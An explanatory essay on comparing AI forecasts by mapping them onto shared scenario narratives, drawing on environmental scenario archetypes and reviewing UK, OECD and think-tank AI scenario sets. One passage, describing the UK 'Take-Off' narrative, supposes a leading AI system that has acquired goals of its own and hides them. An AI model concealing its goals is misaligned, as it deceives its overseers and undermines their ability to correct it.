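# Mapping AI Forecasts onto Shared Scenario Narratives

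## Why AI forecasts are hard to compare and what a shared narrative adds

Mapping AI forecasts onto shared narratives is a way to compare predictions that have different targets, periods and assumptions. It starts with a few written narratives of how the future might unfold, each with its assumptions stated. An analyst can then match each existing forecast to a narrative, or forecasters can read the narratives first and give estimates under each one. Climate researchers have long done this with five shared narratives, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways.

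Forecasts of economic growth show why it is useful to map AI forecasts onto a shared narrative. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen estimates of what AI will add to annual growth. The lowest, 0.07 percentage points, comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. The highest, 30 percent, comes from GATE, a combined model of AI development, automation and economic growth by Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI. The average of the two is about 15 percent.

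Neither author would defend 15 percent, because neither one's assumptions lead to it. Acemoglu assumes that 20 percent of US work tasks are exposed to AI and that firms will profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years. AI would then affect 4.6 percent of all tasks, saving an average of 27 percent of the labour cost on each. Productivity would rise by at most 0.71 percent over the decade, and he thinks even this is generous, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In GATE, investment in computing power exceeds a tenth of world output and AI can do most tasks within two decades. Acemoglu's figure is an upper bound rather than his best guess, and Erdil has written that he does not personally expect 30 percent growth over the next ten years, though GATE produces it under some reasonable settings.

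The two figures also measure different things. Acemoglu's is an addition to US total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital), while GATE's is the whole growth rate of the world economy. Such mismatches are easy to miss. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a commentary on the same spread of forecasts, compares Acemoglu's 0.71 percent with an 18 percent scenario by the economist Anton Korinek and gives the difference as 25-fold. But 0.71 percent is a ten-year total and 18 percent is an annual rate, so the ratio per year is about 250. The commentary is more convincing when it traces the spread to three assumptions (which tasks AI can do, how quickly institutions let firms use it, and whether AI can automate research itself) and rejects averaging the extremes as a guide to policy.

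### The kinds of forecast

Expert surveys ask AI specialists when some milestone will arrive. The wording of the question is fixed, but each respondent makes private assumptions about everything else, such as how much money goes into AI or whether governments intervene, and these assumptions seldom reach the published result. That result is a spread of personal probabilities, usually summarized as a median. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The same median had been 2060 a year earlier, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked. When the surveyors asked about "full automation of labor" instead, the median was 2116.

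Crowd forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold ask many people the same question and reward accuracy with points or money. Participants take as given the resolution criteria, the written rules the platform will use to decide the answer, and the platform combines their forecasts into an aggregate that changes when they revise them. Metaculus's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a term with several definitions) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues suspect that these dates lean early because a rule concrete enough to settle a bet usually describes something narrower and easier to achieve than what survey respondents have in mind.

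Trend extrapolations extend a measured curve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end. Extending the trend gives a date when agents can handle a project that would take a person a week. This assumes that whatever drove the curve will keep driving it and that the method of measurement stays the same. According to *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind such projections, the date is meaningful only if the observations are comparable and the error bars allow for changes in how task length is measured.

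Timeline models forecast from a mechanism instead of extending a trend line. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report estimated how much computation would match a human brain, projected when developers could afford that much, and reached a median date of around 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and it gives a range for how long it would take to get from human-level systems to far stronger ones. These models produce probability distributions over dates or speeds, and the results depend heavily on a few uncertain inputs. For example, modest changes in the brain estimate shift Cotra's result by decades.

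Most economic models take AI's abilities as an input and calculate productivity, output or wages from them. Acemoglu's calculation, for example, assumes the share of tasks exposed to AI and doesn't test it. GATE is unusual in calculating capability within the model. The papers are also less independent than their number suggests. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times his result. A study from the Bank for International Settlements assumed 1.5 points of extra productivity growth a year, based partly on a Goldman Sachs forecast. That forecast has its own row among Cunningham's fourteen, so averaging the column counts Goldman Sachs's judgement twice.

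Scenario reports assume a chain of premises and describe a sequence of events, explaining why each leads to the next. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows present-day systems through the automation of AI research to very rapid gains in capability. These reports often give dates but no probability for the story as a whole, and a writer may think a story is worth telling without thinking it is the most likely one.

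### The terms, on one example

Sarma and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Each prediction is a forecast, meaning a claim about what will happen that includes a date, a quantity or a probability. Both could come true, even though they sound opposed.

A narrative, or storyline, is a written account of how one possible future unfolds and why. It comes with no probability, although a reader may assign one. In a slow-uptake story, for example, a company has a system in 2030 that does most office work, but hospitals, insurers and courts then spend fifteen years settling who is liable for its mistakes, firms reorganise slowly, and the employment figures barely move before 2045. In a quick-uptake story, the same system helps firms install it, and jobs shift within two or three years. In a stall story, research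 runs into trouble in 2028 and no such system exists even in 2045. Together, the three stories form a small narrative set.

A key assumption is a stated premise that distinguishes one narrative from the others. For example, "Firms need more than a decade to absorb a capability that already exists" separates slow uptake from quick uptake. An archetype is more general than any one story. Many authors might independently write scenarios in which AI capability advances quickly and the economy adopts it slowly. Even if the dates, countries and industries differ, these scenarios all belong to the archetype "fast capability, slow uptake".

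A conditional forecast is an estimate of what would happen if a stated narrative or event came true. For example, an economist might forecast that if a system that does most office work exists by 2030, unemployment in 2035 will still be below 6 percent. The economist need not believe that any such system is coming.

In the example, the economist's original forecast of "no major labour effect until 2045" fits the slow-uptake and stall stories equally well. We cannot tell from it whether the economist expects firms to adopt AI slowly or the technology to fail.

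### Sorting afterwards and aligning beforehand

One approach is to assign each finished study to a narrative or archetype based on its premises. Sarma and colleagues did this for expert views on AGI, using three questions: whether scaling up today's methods will be enough to reach AGI, how fast the economy will absorb new capabilities, and how fast capabilities will grow once AI reaches human level. "Scaling maximalists" think today's methods are nearly sufficient and expect AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think AGI will require new ideas and expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" may accept an early date for AGI but expect economic transformation in the 2040s or later.

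Mapping forecasts onto shared narratives helps readers compare many forecasts at once. It shows which ones conflict, which only appear to, and what evidence would count against each. It also works on any forecast already published, as long as the text contains enough clues to place it. Otherwise, the person classifying it has to guess, and Sarma and colleagues concede that many experts hold mixtures of these positions.

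Sorting finished studies can't show why they disagree, because they differ in too many ways at once. Acemoglu and the Epoch team differ on capability, adoption, investment, region and the quantity they measure. Readers can't tell from the papers how much Acemoglu's estimate would change if he accepted Epoch's view of what AI will be able to do.

Forecasts can be aligned beforehand by giving all forecasters or modellers the same narratives before they produce their numbers. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) gave three accounts of AI in 2030 to 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 forecasters with a record of high accuracy and 401 members of the public. In the slow account, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical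 tasks. The accounts described only what AI could do, and respondents judged adoption themselves. They estimated the probability of each account, forecast growth under each, and made an unconditional forecast based on everything they believed.

A little arithmetic shows why this helps. If *p* is the probability someone gives to rapid progress, then the growth they should expect overall is

*p* × (growth if progress is rapid) + (1 − *p*) × (growth otherwise).

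Suppose the economist and the researcher from the earlier example both expect 3 percent growth. The economist gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and expects 12 percent growth if it happens and 2 percent if it doesn't (1.2 + 1.8 = 3). The researcher gives it a 50 percent chance and expects growth of 4 percent or 2 percent (2 + 1 = 3). Their headline forecasts are identical, but the economist thinks rapid progress is much less likely than the researcher does and expects it to raise growth much more. Only their conditional forecasts show this disagreement.

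On average, the real economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, but their median unconditional growth forecast was 2.5 percent a year, not far above official projections. Under rapid progress, their median rose to only 3.3 percent for the years to 2030 and 3.5 percent for the late 2040s, when the AI professionals expected 5.3 percent. Karger and colleagues then split the variance of the forecasts into a part due to different probabilities for the three scenarios and a part due to different expectations within them. For long-run outcomes, the experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Karger and colleagues present this as evidence against Cunningham, who on their reading had attributed the main disagreement to the pace of capability progress.

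If the economists are right, much of the argument about AI and growth focuses on the wrong question. Judging by their median forecasts, an economist who became certain of rapid AI progress would raise their growth forecast for 2030 by less than one percentage point. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives the economists' reasons: slow and uneven adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and ageing populations. Anyone who expects explosive growth would have to answer those claims.

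The finding has limits. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted finished the survey. Reweighting the economists by experience and region changed the results little, but it cannot correct for unrecorded differences. Respondents may also have imagined different worlds when they read the same few paragraphs. Finally, the rapid scenario differs from the world GATE models, which has vast investment in computing power, so the result does not settle the dispute between Acemoglu and Epoch.

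### Comparability and accuracy

Mapping forecasts onto shared narratives can make them comparable without making them more accurate. If an analyst assigns Cotra's model to a fast-progress narrative, readers can compare it with other forecasts that share its premises, but the model's estimate of the brain's computing power remains just as uncertain. Sarma and colleagues found almost no resolved AGI forecasts that could be used to check a method's record, and no systematic independent replication of Cotra's model or Davidson's.

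A good narrative defines milestones clearly but does not supply the evidence needed to forecast them. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* grew out of an attempt to forecast AI milestones from dated events. The infrastructure worked, but the public record could not support the analysis without strong additional assumptions. The paper concludes that a criterion can be well defined even when the evidence for forecasting it is missing.

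Shared narratives can also introduce the same error into everyone's work. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and improvement will continue, and they don't develop a scenario of long stagnation, so a forecaster who expects one does not fit well into any of their archetypes. Aligning forecasts beforehand has a different problem, which is that many of them can never be tested. In 2030, one of the three scenarios that Karger and colleagues wrote will match events best, and only the forecasts that respondents made under that scenario can be checked against actual growth figures.

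## How environmental assessments sort scenario studies into archetypes

Environmental researchers have sorted finished scenarios on a larger scale than anyone has sorted AI forecasts. By the 2010s, they had published more scenarios than a government official could use. The scenarios were stories about population, trade, farming and technology, often with figures. They covered different regions and had different end dates. Researchers grouped them into archetypes to make them easier to read.

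### Six families of scenario

The most widely used set of archetypes comes from van Vuuren, Kok and colleagues (2012), in *Scenarios in Global Environmental Assessments*. They compared the storylines of global scenarios and their assumed trends in key variables such as population and economic growth. They then grouped scenarios with a similar logic into six "families", because they expected a shared logic to produce similar numbers too.

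In economic optimism, competition and open markets produce fast growth. Reformed markets is similar, but governments correct market failures. Global sustainable development relies on international cooperation, efficient technology and changes in how people live. In regional competition, countries turn to self-reliance and sovereignty, and tensions rise between regions. In regional sustainability, people also turn away from globalisation, which they blame for eroding traditional values, but they aim for a sustainable local life. In business as usual, historical trends continue.

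The table lists some of the underlying assumptions that Sitas, Harmáčková and colleagues (2019) set out in *Exploring the usefulness of scenario archetypes in science-policy processes*.

| Family | Economic growth | Population growth | Technology | Main objective | Environmental protection | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic optimism | Very rapid | Low | Rapid | Economic growth | Reactive | Globalisation |
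| Reformed markets | Rapid | Low | Rapid | Various goals | Reactive and proactive | Globalisation |
| Global sustainable development | Slow to rapid | Low | Medium to rapid | Global sustainability | Proactive | Globalisation |
| Regional sustainability | Medium | Medium | Medium to rapid | Local sustainability | Proactive | Trade barriers |
| Regional competition | Slow | High | Slow | Security | Reactive | Trade barriers |
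| Business as usual | Medium | Medium | Medium | Not defined | Reactive and proactive | Weak globalisation |

To place a new scenario, an analyst reads it for these assumptions and finds the closest row. If countries put up trade barriers, the scenario fits either regional competition or regional sustainability. It belongs to regional competition if governments raise the barriers for security and deal with pollution only after the damage is done, and to regional sustainability if local communities protect their surroundings in advance.

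Some of the assumptions don't help much in sorting scenarios. Global sustainable development allows anything from slow to rapid growth, so a growth figure alone can't rule it out. Business as usual has medium values for most assumptions and no defined objective, so it is easy to put scenarios there that fit no other family. The full table also includes vulnerability to climate change, which is more a result of a scenario than a premise. If an analyst sorts scenarios by their results and then reports the typical results of each family, those findings will partly reflect the sorting.

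### The biodiversity assessments

The largest application came from IPBES, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, which reports to governments on the state of nature. In 2018 its member states approved regional assessments for Africa, the Americas, Asia-Pacific, and Europe and Central Asia. Each had a chapter on possible futures that used archetypes. Volunteer experts nominated by governments or organisations wrote the assessments. Their task was to assess existing research, so they could not write new scenarios to fill gaps.

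*Synthesizing plausible futures for biodiversity and ecosystem services* (Harrison, Harmáčková and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team for Europe and Central Asia chose which scenarios to sort into archetypes. They searched a database of peer-reviewed research and added other reports they knew of, going back to 2005. They kept only exploratory scenarios, which describe what could happen, and left out those about what should happen. They also dropped any study that covered a single driver of change or an area smaller than a country. This left 436 scenarios from 143 studies.

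The team chose its archetypes before the main review began, but made some changes after a quick look at the material. They dropped the reformed markets archetype because in regional studies it mostly meant a turn towards sustainable policy, so it overlapped with global sustainable development. They added an inequality archetype, which had become more common in the literature, particularly since climate researchers made it one of the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs).

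The team then recorded the assumptions of every scenario in a database. Where possible, they converted the categories of an earlier classification of more than 160 scenarios by Hunt and colleagues (2012) into their own. This covered all the global scenario sets and a large share of the European ones. For the rest, they compared each scenario's account of population, economy, technology and other drivers with published descriptions of the archetypes, and chose the best match. They assigned every scenario to exactly one archetype.

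This was efficient, but many of the assignments therefore rely on the judgement of Hunt and colleagues. If they misread a popular global set, the mistake would carry over to every study that reused that set.

After sorting the scenarios, Harrison and colleagues described what tends to happen under each archetype. They drew on a second review, covering 37 modelling papers that projected how scenario assumptions would affect nature and what people get from it, such as food and clean water. Every archetype involves trade-offs between these benefits, which the societies in the scenarios settle according to their political values. Scenarios in which governments act early and build environmental aims into all areas of policy generally handle the trade-offs better than scenarios with isolated environmental policies. The team estimated that archetypes that aim for a balanced supply of nature's benefits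 and take account of many different values would meet the most international targets on biodiversity and development.

No single study could have supported statements this broad, but they deserve some caution. The team used expert opinion to link archetypes to targets. They judged the reliability of each estimate by how many papers projected the effect and whether those papers agreed on its direction, which works only if the papers are reasonably independent. The 37 papers yielded 3,151 database entries, about 85 each, so many agreeing results could come from a few models with similar assumptions. The finding that early action works best also follows partly from how the archetypes are defined, because proactive environmental protection is one of the defining assumptions of the sustainability archetypes.

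The other regional teams worked differently. The African team classified 26 storylines from six core studies, most of which other researchers had already classified. The Asia-Pacific team sorted 204 narratives from 61 articles. The Americas team presented model results for three pathways that all belong to one archetype, a "great transition" to sustainability.

IPBES had hoped that a common set of archetypes would allow comparison between regions, but according to Sitas and colleagues these differences made it impossible. Some teams had picked their archetypes before the coordination meetings, and the decision to compare regions came after work had begun. The teams also had unequal time and staff, so some analysed their archetypes in far more depth than others. At the draft stage, the global assessment used the families of van Vuuren and colleagues instead of the regional versions, and applied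 them only to global studies.

### What the sorters thought of the method

In December 2017, Sitas and colleagues sent an online survey to 43 experts to ask their views on this work. They chose experts who had worked on the scenario chapters or in related IPBES groups, and 30 replied. The researchers also analysed the text of the chapters and notes from IPBES workshops.

The respondents valued archetypes most for condensing a large and varied literature. Archetypes gave them a common framework for scenarios from different places and scales, and helped them cover subjects that individual scenarios rarely treat together, such as biodiversity and human well-being. They also found archetypes useful for explaining results to policymakers and starting discussion of a decision's consequences.

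The assessment teams relied on expert opinion to assign scenarios to archetypes, even with published classifications as a guide. Because they had fixed the archetypes in advance, they sometimes forced a scenario into one regardless of fit, and sometimes left out a scenario that fitted none. They had no method for recording how well a scenario matched its archetype, so readers of the finished chapter can't tell a good match from a forced one.

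Respondents also thought that the method oversimplified. A local study might be built around an unusual idea, which would be lost once the study was classified as regional sustainability. Some respondents found the archetypes too conventional and too Western. Global archetypes also transferred badly to smaller scales. In Africa, for example, they failed to reflect how much depends on government capacity and the influence of outside markets. And because they treated a society as a whole, they hid who gains and loses within it.

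The survey asked people to judge a method they had chosen or worked with themselves, and the researchers invited respondents to become co-authors of the paper, which some did. This is a reason to discount the praise more than the criticism. But the survey also gave respondents five general challenges to agree or disagree with, and people agree with a plausible list more readily than they would write it themselves. The complaints about forced and omitted scenarios are stronger evidence because they concern specific things that happened during the work.

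Respondents said the drawbacks would not seriously reduce the value of archetypes to decision makers as long as authors were open about them. But hardly any respondents came from policy or practice, and Sitas and colleagues note that few if any studies have checked whether archetypes influence decisions. During the IPBES review, some national representatives asked for presentations of the archetype results, and others needed the approach explained.

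### One archetype at several scales

The complaint about scale can be tested. If an archetype means the same thing everywhere, a global scenario and a local scenario with the same label should share their main assumptions. Pedde, Kok and colleagues (2019) checked this for the SSPs in *Archetyping shared socioeconomic pathways across scales*, using the written narratives rather than the numbers that modelling teams have attached to them.

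Four of the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) were used as archetypes. SSP2 was left out because it takes the middle course on everything and has no clear identity. SSP1 is a world of cooperation and sustainability. In SSP3, society fragments and the environment deteriorates. SSP4 has green technology and effective institutions, but mainly for a globally connected elite. SSP5 is a market-driven world in which fossil fuels drive economic growth and inequality falls.

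The researchers first matched these global narratives to four older archetypes from the Global Scenario Group, whose work also underlies most of the IPBES archetypes. They compared trends in society, technology, economy, environment and policy, and acknowledged that such matching is "simple and rather subjective". SSP1 matched the "great transition" archetype in every area, and SSP3 matched "barbarization". SSP5 matched "market forces" except that society gets worse in the archetype and better in SSP5. SSP4 was the worst fit. Its governments push strongly for sustainability, as in the "policy reform" archetype, but its society is unequal, whereas policy reform assumes a fair one.

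Next they gathered versions of the same four narratives for smaller areas: Europe, the Iberian Peninsula, Scotland, two municipalities in Hungary, and five central Asian countries. Local people and officials had helped write these versions, choosing what mattered in their own region and then matching their story to the corresponding global or European SSP.

To compare all these texts, the researchers used a common code from cultural theory, a branch of anthropology that distinguishes four worldviews by how tightly social rules limit individual choice and how strongly people belong to a group. They drew on earlier literature to compile typical statements of each worldview on a range of subjects, including the three below.

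| Worldview | Economic growth | Nature | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | Desirable with conditions | A wilderness to tame | Control |
| Egalitarian | Undesirable | Fragile | Prevent harm |
| Individualist | Desirable without conditions | Robust, a resource | Leave it to the market |
| Fatalist | Desirable but uncontrollable | Capricious and hazardous | Cope |

Three of the researchers then independently matched the statements in each narrative to these worldviews. Their matches gave the percentage of each worldview in every narrative, for each region and period.

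In each global narrative, one worldview accounted for more than 70 percent of the statements, and SSP1 was entirely egalitarian and SSP5 entirely individualist. The regional versions were more mixed, above all for SSP5. The European version was strongly individualist, the Scottish one combined individualist and hierarchist statements, and the Hungarian and Iberian ones moved towards egalitarian and fatalist views in later periods. One scenario labelled SSP5 may therefore assume that nature can withstand whatever the economy does to it, while another comes to treat nature as fragile or dangerous, so readers can't rely on the label to tell them what a scenario assumes about environmental limits.

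Some of this spread may come from the coders, who disagreed more about SSP5 than about any other narrative. For instance, a remark that people don't care about the environment could count as individualist or fatalist. SSP1 provides firmer evidence because the coders agreed about it most. Its global version is wholly egalitarian, with change coming from people's shared values, while the central Asian version relies more on a strong government to achieve sustainability. Both belong to the great transition archetype, but they differ on who has to act, which a policymaker would want to know.

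The coders ignored population growth, one of the assumptions in the six-family table, because it fits none of the code's four worldviews. All three coders co-wrote the study and knew the SSPs and cultural theory well. Pedde and colleagues chose them so that they would share an understanding of both, which probably made them agree more than outsiders would have.

### Whether six families cover the future

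In *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development* (2024), Henrik Carlsen of the Stockholm Environment Institute accepts that the vast majority of sustainability scenarios map onto a few archetypes. But he doubts that the future will therefore probably look like one of the six families, and asks whether the archetypes cover a wide enough range of possibilities to prepare anyone for a surprise. He pictures the possible futures as a cone that widens with time. Even a large set of scenarios can cluster in one part of the cone or leave one side of it empty.

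The fact that nearly every published scenario fits one of the six families is only weak evidence that the families cover the plausible futures, because scenario writers with shared habits would produce the same result. Suppose someone starts with even odds between two explanations. Either the families cover the plausible futures, or they don't and writers keep returning to the same six stories. Analysts might have a 95 percent chance of placing nearly every scenario under the first explanation and an 85 percent chance under the second. Seeing that nearly everything fits should then raise confidence in coverage from 50 percent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53 percent. The 95 and 85 percent figures are invented, but any two that are close together give much the same answer.

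There are good reasons to think the habits are shared. The IPBES teams took their archetypes from sets that largely go back to the Global Scenario Group's work of the 1990s. Some respondents to the survey by Sitas and colleagues thought the archetypes leaned towards Western views. Sitas and colleagues suggest that this bias may come from influential earlier sets, such as the climate panel's emissions scenarios of 2000. In the review by Harrison and colleagues, 64 percent of the scenario studies came from Western Europe. The regional narratives that Pedde and colleagues compared were supposed to be consistent with the global SSPs, so their rough fit is unsurprising.

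The Asia-Pacific storylines are not a fair test of whether scenarios fall naturally into the archetypes. About 65 percent of them followed their authors' own ideas rather than any known set, so it would be some evidence for the archetypes if these storylines fit them. But the people who sorted them started with the archetypes already defined, and the survey describes scenarios that assessment teams forced into an archetype or left out. A fair test would need sorters who could answer "none of these" and who reported how often they did.

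The categories are also so broad that very different scenarios can fit the same one. "Very rapid" growth has no upper limit, so based on growth and technology alone, GATE's world of 30 percent annual growth from AI would fall under economic optimism, alongside scenarios of an ordinary boom. That classification would fit the table but hide almost everything that makes GATE's world unusual.

One way to look for gaps in a set of scenarios is to measure how different the scenarios are from each other. Among the SSPs, Carlsen reports that SSP2 and SSP4 are the closest pair (2.2) and SSP1 and SSP3 the furthest apart (5.6). These distances can show that scenarios are nearly duplicates, but they can't reveal a missing future, because they only compare scenarios that somebody has written. Carlsen also had ChatGPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, compare the narratives, and it picked out similar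 pairs in under fifteen minutes. He hopes that such tools will help people write less conventional scenarios, though that is much harder than finding similarities between existing ones.

Existing scenario studies include futures that fit none of the six families. The full assumption table has no entry for how income or power is distributed, and a few years after its publication the European team had to add an archetype for inequality. There is also no family for collapse. The nearest is regional competition, which still has strong national governments. The Global Scenario Group's set included a "breakdown" archetype, but the African team left it out.

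None of this prevented IPBES from summarising existing scenarios, which was its job. Six categories can organise a literature well even if the future turns out to be something nobody wrote about. But a planner who uses the same six to decide what to prepare for is relying on the scenario writers to have imagined what might happen, and sorting their scenarios provides almost no evidence about whether they did.

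## Choosing a set of AI narratives

Anyone who wants to compare AI forecasts can write new narratives or borrow a published set. Borrowing takes less work, and governments and think tanks published several sets in 2025 and 2026. But most of these sets were meant to help officials prepare for trouble, and a set that does this well may still sort forecasts badly.

### What a set for comparison needs

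Readers must be able to find each narrative's assumptions and check them. "AI progress slows" is too vague, since two people can agree with it while imagining very different systems. "In mid-2030, AI can finish half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a week" is better because a forecaster can say whether they expect it, and someone can check in 2030 whether it happened.

The narratives should differ on the points that forecasters dispute. A set that varies only the speed of progress would put many of the experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues in the same narrative and hide their main disagreement, which was about AI's economic effects.

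The set should also cover the range of futures that informed people consider plausible. Someone who expects AI in 2030 to work much as it does now needs a narrative as much as someone who expects superintelligence.

No set of narratives will cover every forecast, so sorters need a "none of these" category. Without it, they will force some matches, as the biodiversity assessors did. They should also record why they put each forecast in that category, because if ten end up there for the same reason, the set is probably missing a narrative.

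A planner who is stress-testing a policy instead wants futures that might break it. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on automating scenario planning, lists the usual criteria for a scenario. It should be plausible, consistent and relevant to the decision at hand, and it should challenge what the organisation expects. The last criterion makes scenarios less useful for comparing forecasts, because organisations often expect what most forecasters predict.

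The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), written to test British policy, contains no largely benign scenario. Most of the experts consulted thought a good outcome would need government action, and the scenarios had to leave out UK government action. *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (July 2025), from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, has a similar gap. It omits the case in which powerful open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) exist without large-scale misuse. The think tank did not consider this case unlikely, but thought misuse mattered more to policymakers. A forecaster who expects cheap and mostly harmless open models therefore has no matching narrative in either set.

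### How the UK government built its set

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, developed its first set of AI narratives in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. It began with 27 uncertainties about AI and grouped them under five headings: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and cooperation between countries. For each heading, it wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which form the ends of an "axis of uncertainty". On the capability axis, for example, one end is gradual improvement in systems that respond to requests under human oversight, and the other is an early AGI that sets its own goals and improves itself.

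Five axes with two ends each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The office narrowed these down by morphological analysis, listing the possible combinations and removing the incoherent ones. Analysts compare outcomes two at a time instead of judging 32 whole futures, and when two outcomes can't coexist, they remove every combination that contains both. Five axes give 40 pairs to check, and each rejected pair rules out 8 of the 32 combinations. This left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the ones they found diverse and interesting enough. The office wrote up the five that remained as full narratives, with some less extreme outcomes.

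The method is quick, but each judgement about a pair has a large effect. The Centre for Future Generations used it on nine yes-or-no assumptions, which give 512 combinations, so rejecting a single pair removes 128 of them. The Centre ruled out a US-China arms race without automated AI research, reasoning that AI was unlikely to become a national security priority without the explosive gains from such automation. Yet the current UK set includes a narrative close to this combination, in which AI speeds up research without fully automating it, the world splits into American and Chinese spheres, and conflict in East Asia cuts the supply of chips.

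The Centre's team also ruled out scenarios that combine a clear front-runner with a narrow US lead over China, unless a treaty exists. This rule also excludes a future in which a Chinese developer leads by a year, because that would meet both conditions under the team's definitions. The list of rejected pairs is worth reading before borrowing a set made this way, because the rejections are assumptions too.

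The vote creates a different problem, because experts who choose the most diverse and interesting futures have no reason to choose the ones that match existing forecasts.

### The 2026 scores

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) uses the same method. It separates job loss from AI adoption, which makes six axes, and scores each narrative from 1 to 5 on every axis.

| Narrative | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
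|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what the office considers plausible for 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, and an adoption score of 1 means widespread use.

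In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, and firms use AI widely but give it little freedom to act. Open Frontier has the same capabilities as Slow Burn, but open-weight models nearly match closed ones, which helps both small businesses and criminals. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people still supervise most tasks and unemployment stays stable. Transformation Economy has the same capabilities as Augmented Growth, but two US companies dominate the market and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and the leading system has acquired goals of its own, which it hides.

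Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes in the foreword that she wants departments to use the set as a "shared baseline" for thinking about AI. Forecasters need much the same from a common set, but it matters for mapping that the office gives no likelihoods, assumes no UK policy intervention, and does not treat the narratives as mutually exclusive.

The lack of likelihoods does no harm, since forecasters can supply their own. But because the set leaves out UK policy, forecasts that depend on new British regulation match nothing in it. The office also does not follow this rule fully, since in Augmented Growth the Five Eyes countries, including the UK, agree on international safety standards.

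Letting the narratives overlap is the most awkward choice for conditional forecasting. The probabilities used to weight the forecasts have to add up to 1, and they can't if two narratives can both come true. The office expects the real future to mix elements of all five narratives and perhaps to move from one to another. This works in a policy workshop, but someone who gives Slow Burn a 40 percent chance hasn't said whether a future that turns into Transformation Economy in 2029 counts as Slow Burn.

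The set also lacks a narrative in which AI is capable but its adoption is limited. Every narrative with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The Government Office for Science admits that it generally assumed more capable AI would spread further, and that law, culture or cost might prevent this. Many of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect such barriers to limit adoption.

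Comparing narratives with equal capability doesn't isolate any single assumption either. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 for capability but differ on all five other axes. If an economist expects higher unemployment in Transformation Economy, the cause could be market concentration, faster adoption or the breakdown of cooperation. Labour displacement is also one of that narrative's premises, so a forecaster who predicts unemployment under it is partly repeating what they have just read.

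The Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted the set for its own planning. It assumed high AI capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because it saw its main question as how the health system will use advanced AI. This is reasonable for testing health policy, but a forecast of slow AI progress fits none of these three narratives. If other departments choose their own subsets, they will no longer be working from the same set of narratives, even if they use the same terms.

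### Sets from the OECD and the Centre for Future Generations

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four narratives written for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, to show governments the range of AI capabilities they might face. The main narratives differ in the pace of progress and leave most other things open. In Progress Stalls, for example, the technology could reach its limits while investment and public enthusiasm stay high.

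Each narrative has a score for each of nine abilities, including language, creativity and robotics, where 5 means roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every ability. In Progress Stalls, the scores stay the same. In Progress Slows, language reaches 4 but robotics remains at 2. In Progress Continues, most abilities reach 4. In Progress Accelerates, all reach 5 except the two physical abilities, which reach 4.

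Hobbs and colleagues also extrapolate METR's measurements of task length. For the stall, they double the late-2025 length and hold it there. For the slowdown, each further doubling takes 30 percent longer than the one before. The doubling time stays constant if progress continues, and shrinks by 10 percent with each doubling if progress accelerates. For software engineering in mid-2030, this gives task lengths of 4 hours in the stall, 2 days in the slowdown, 24 days if progress continues, and more than a month if it accelerates.

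Such figures are easy to check, and one has already proved wrong. The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimate that AI could complete 12-hour software tasks by February 2026, the month the OECD published the paper. Twelve hours is three times the limit in Progress Stalls. A forecaster who expects a plateau today needs a version of that scenario that starts from the AI systems of 2026.

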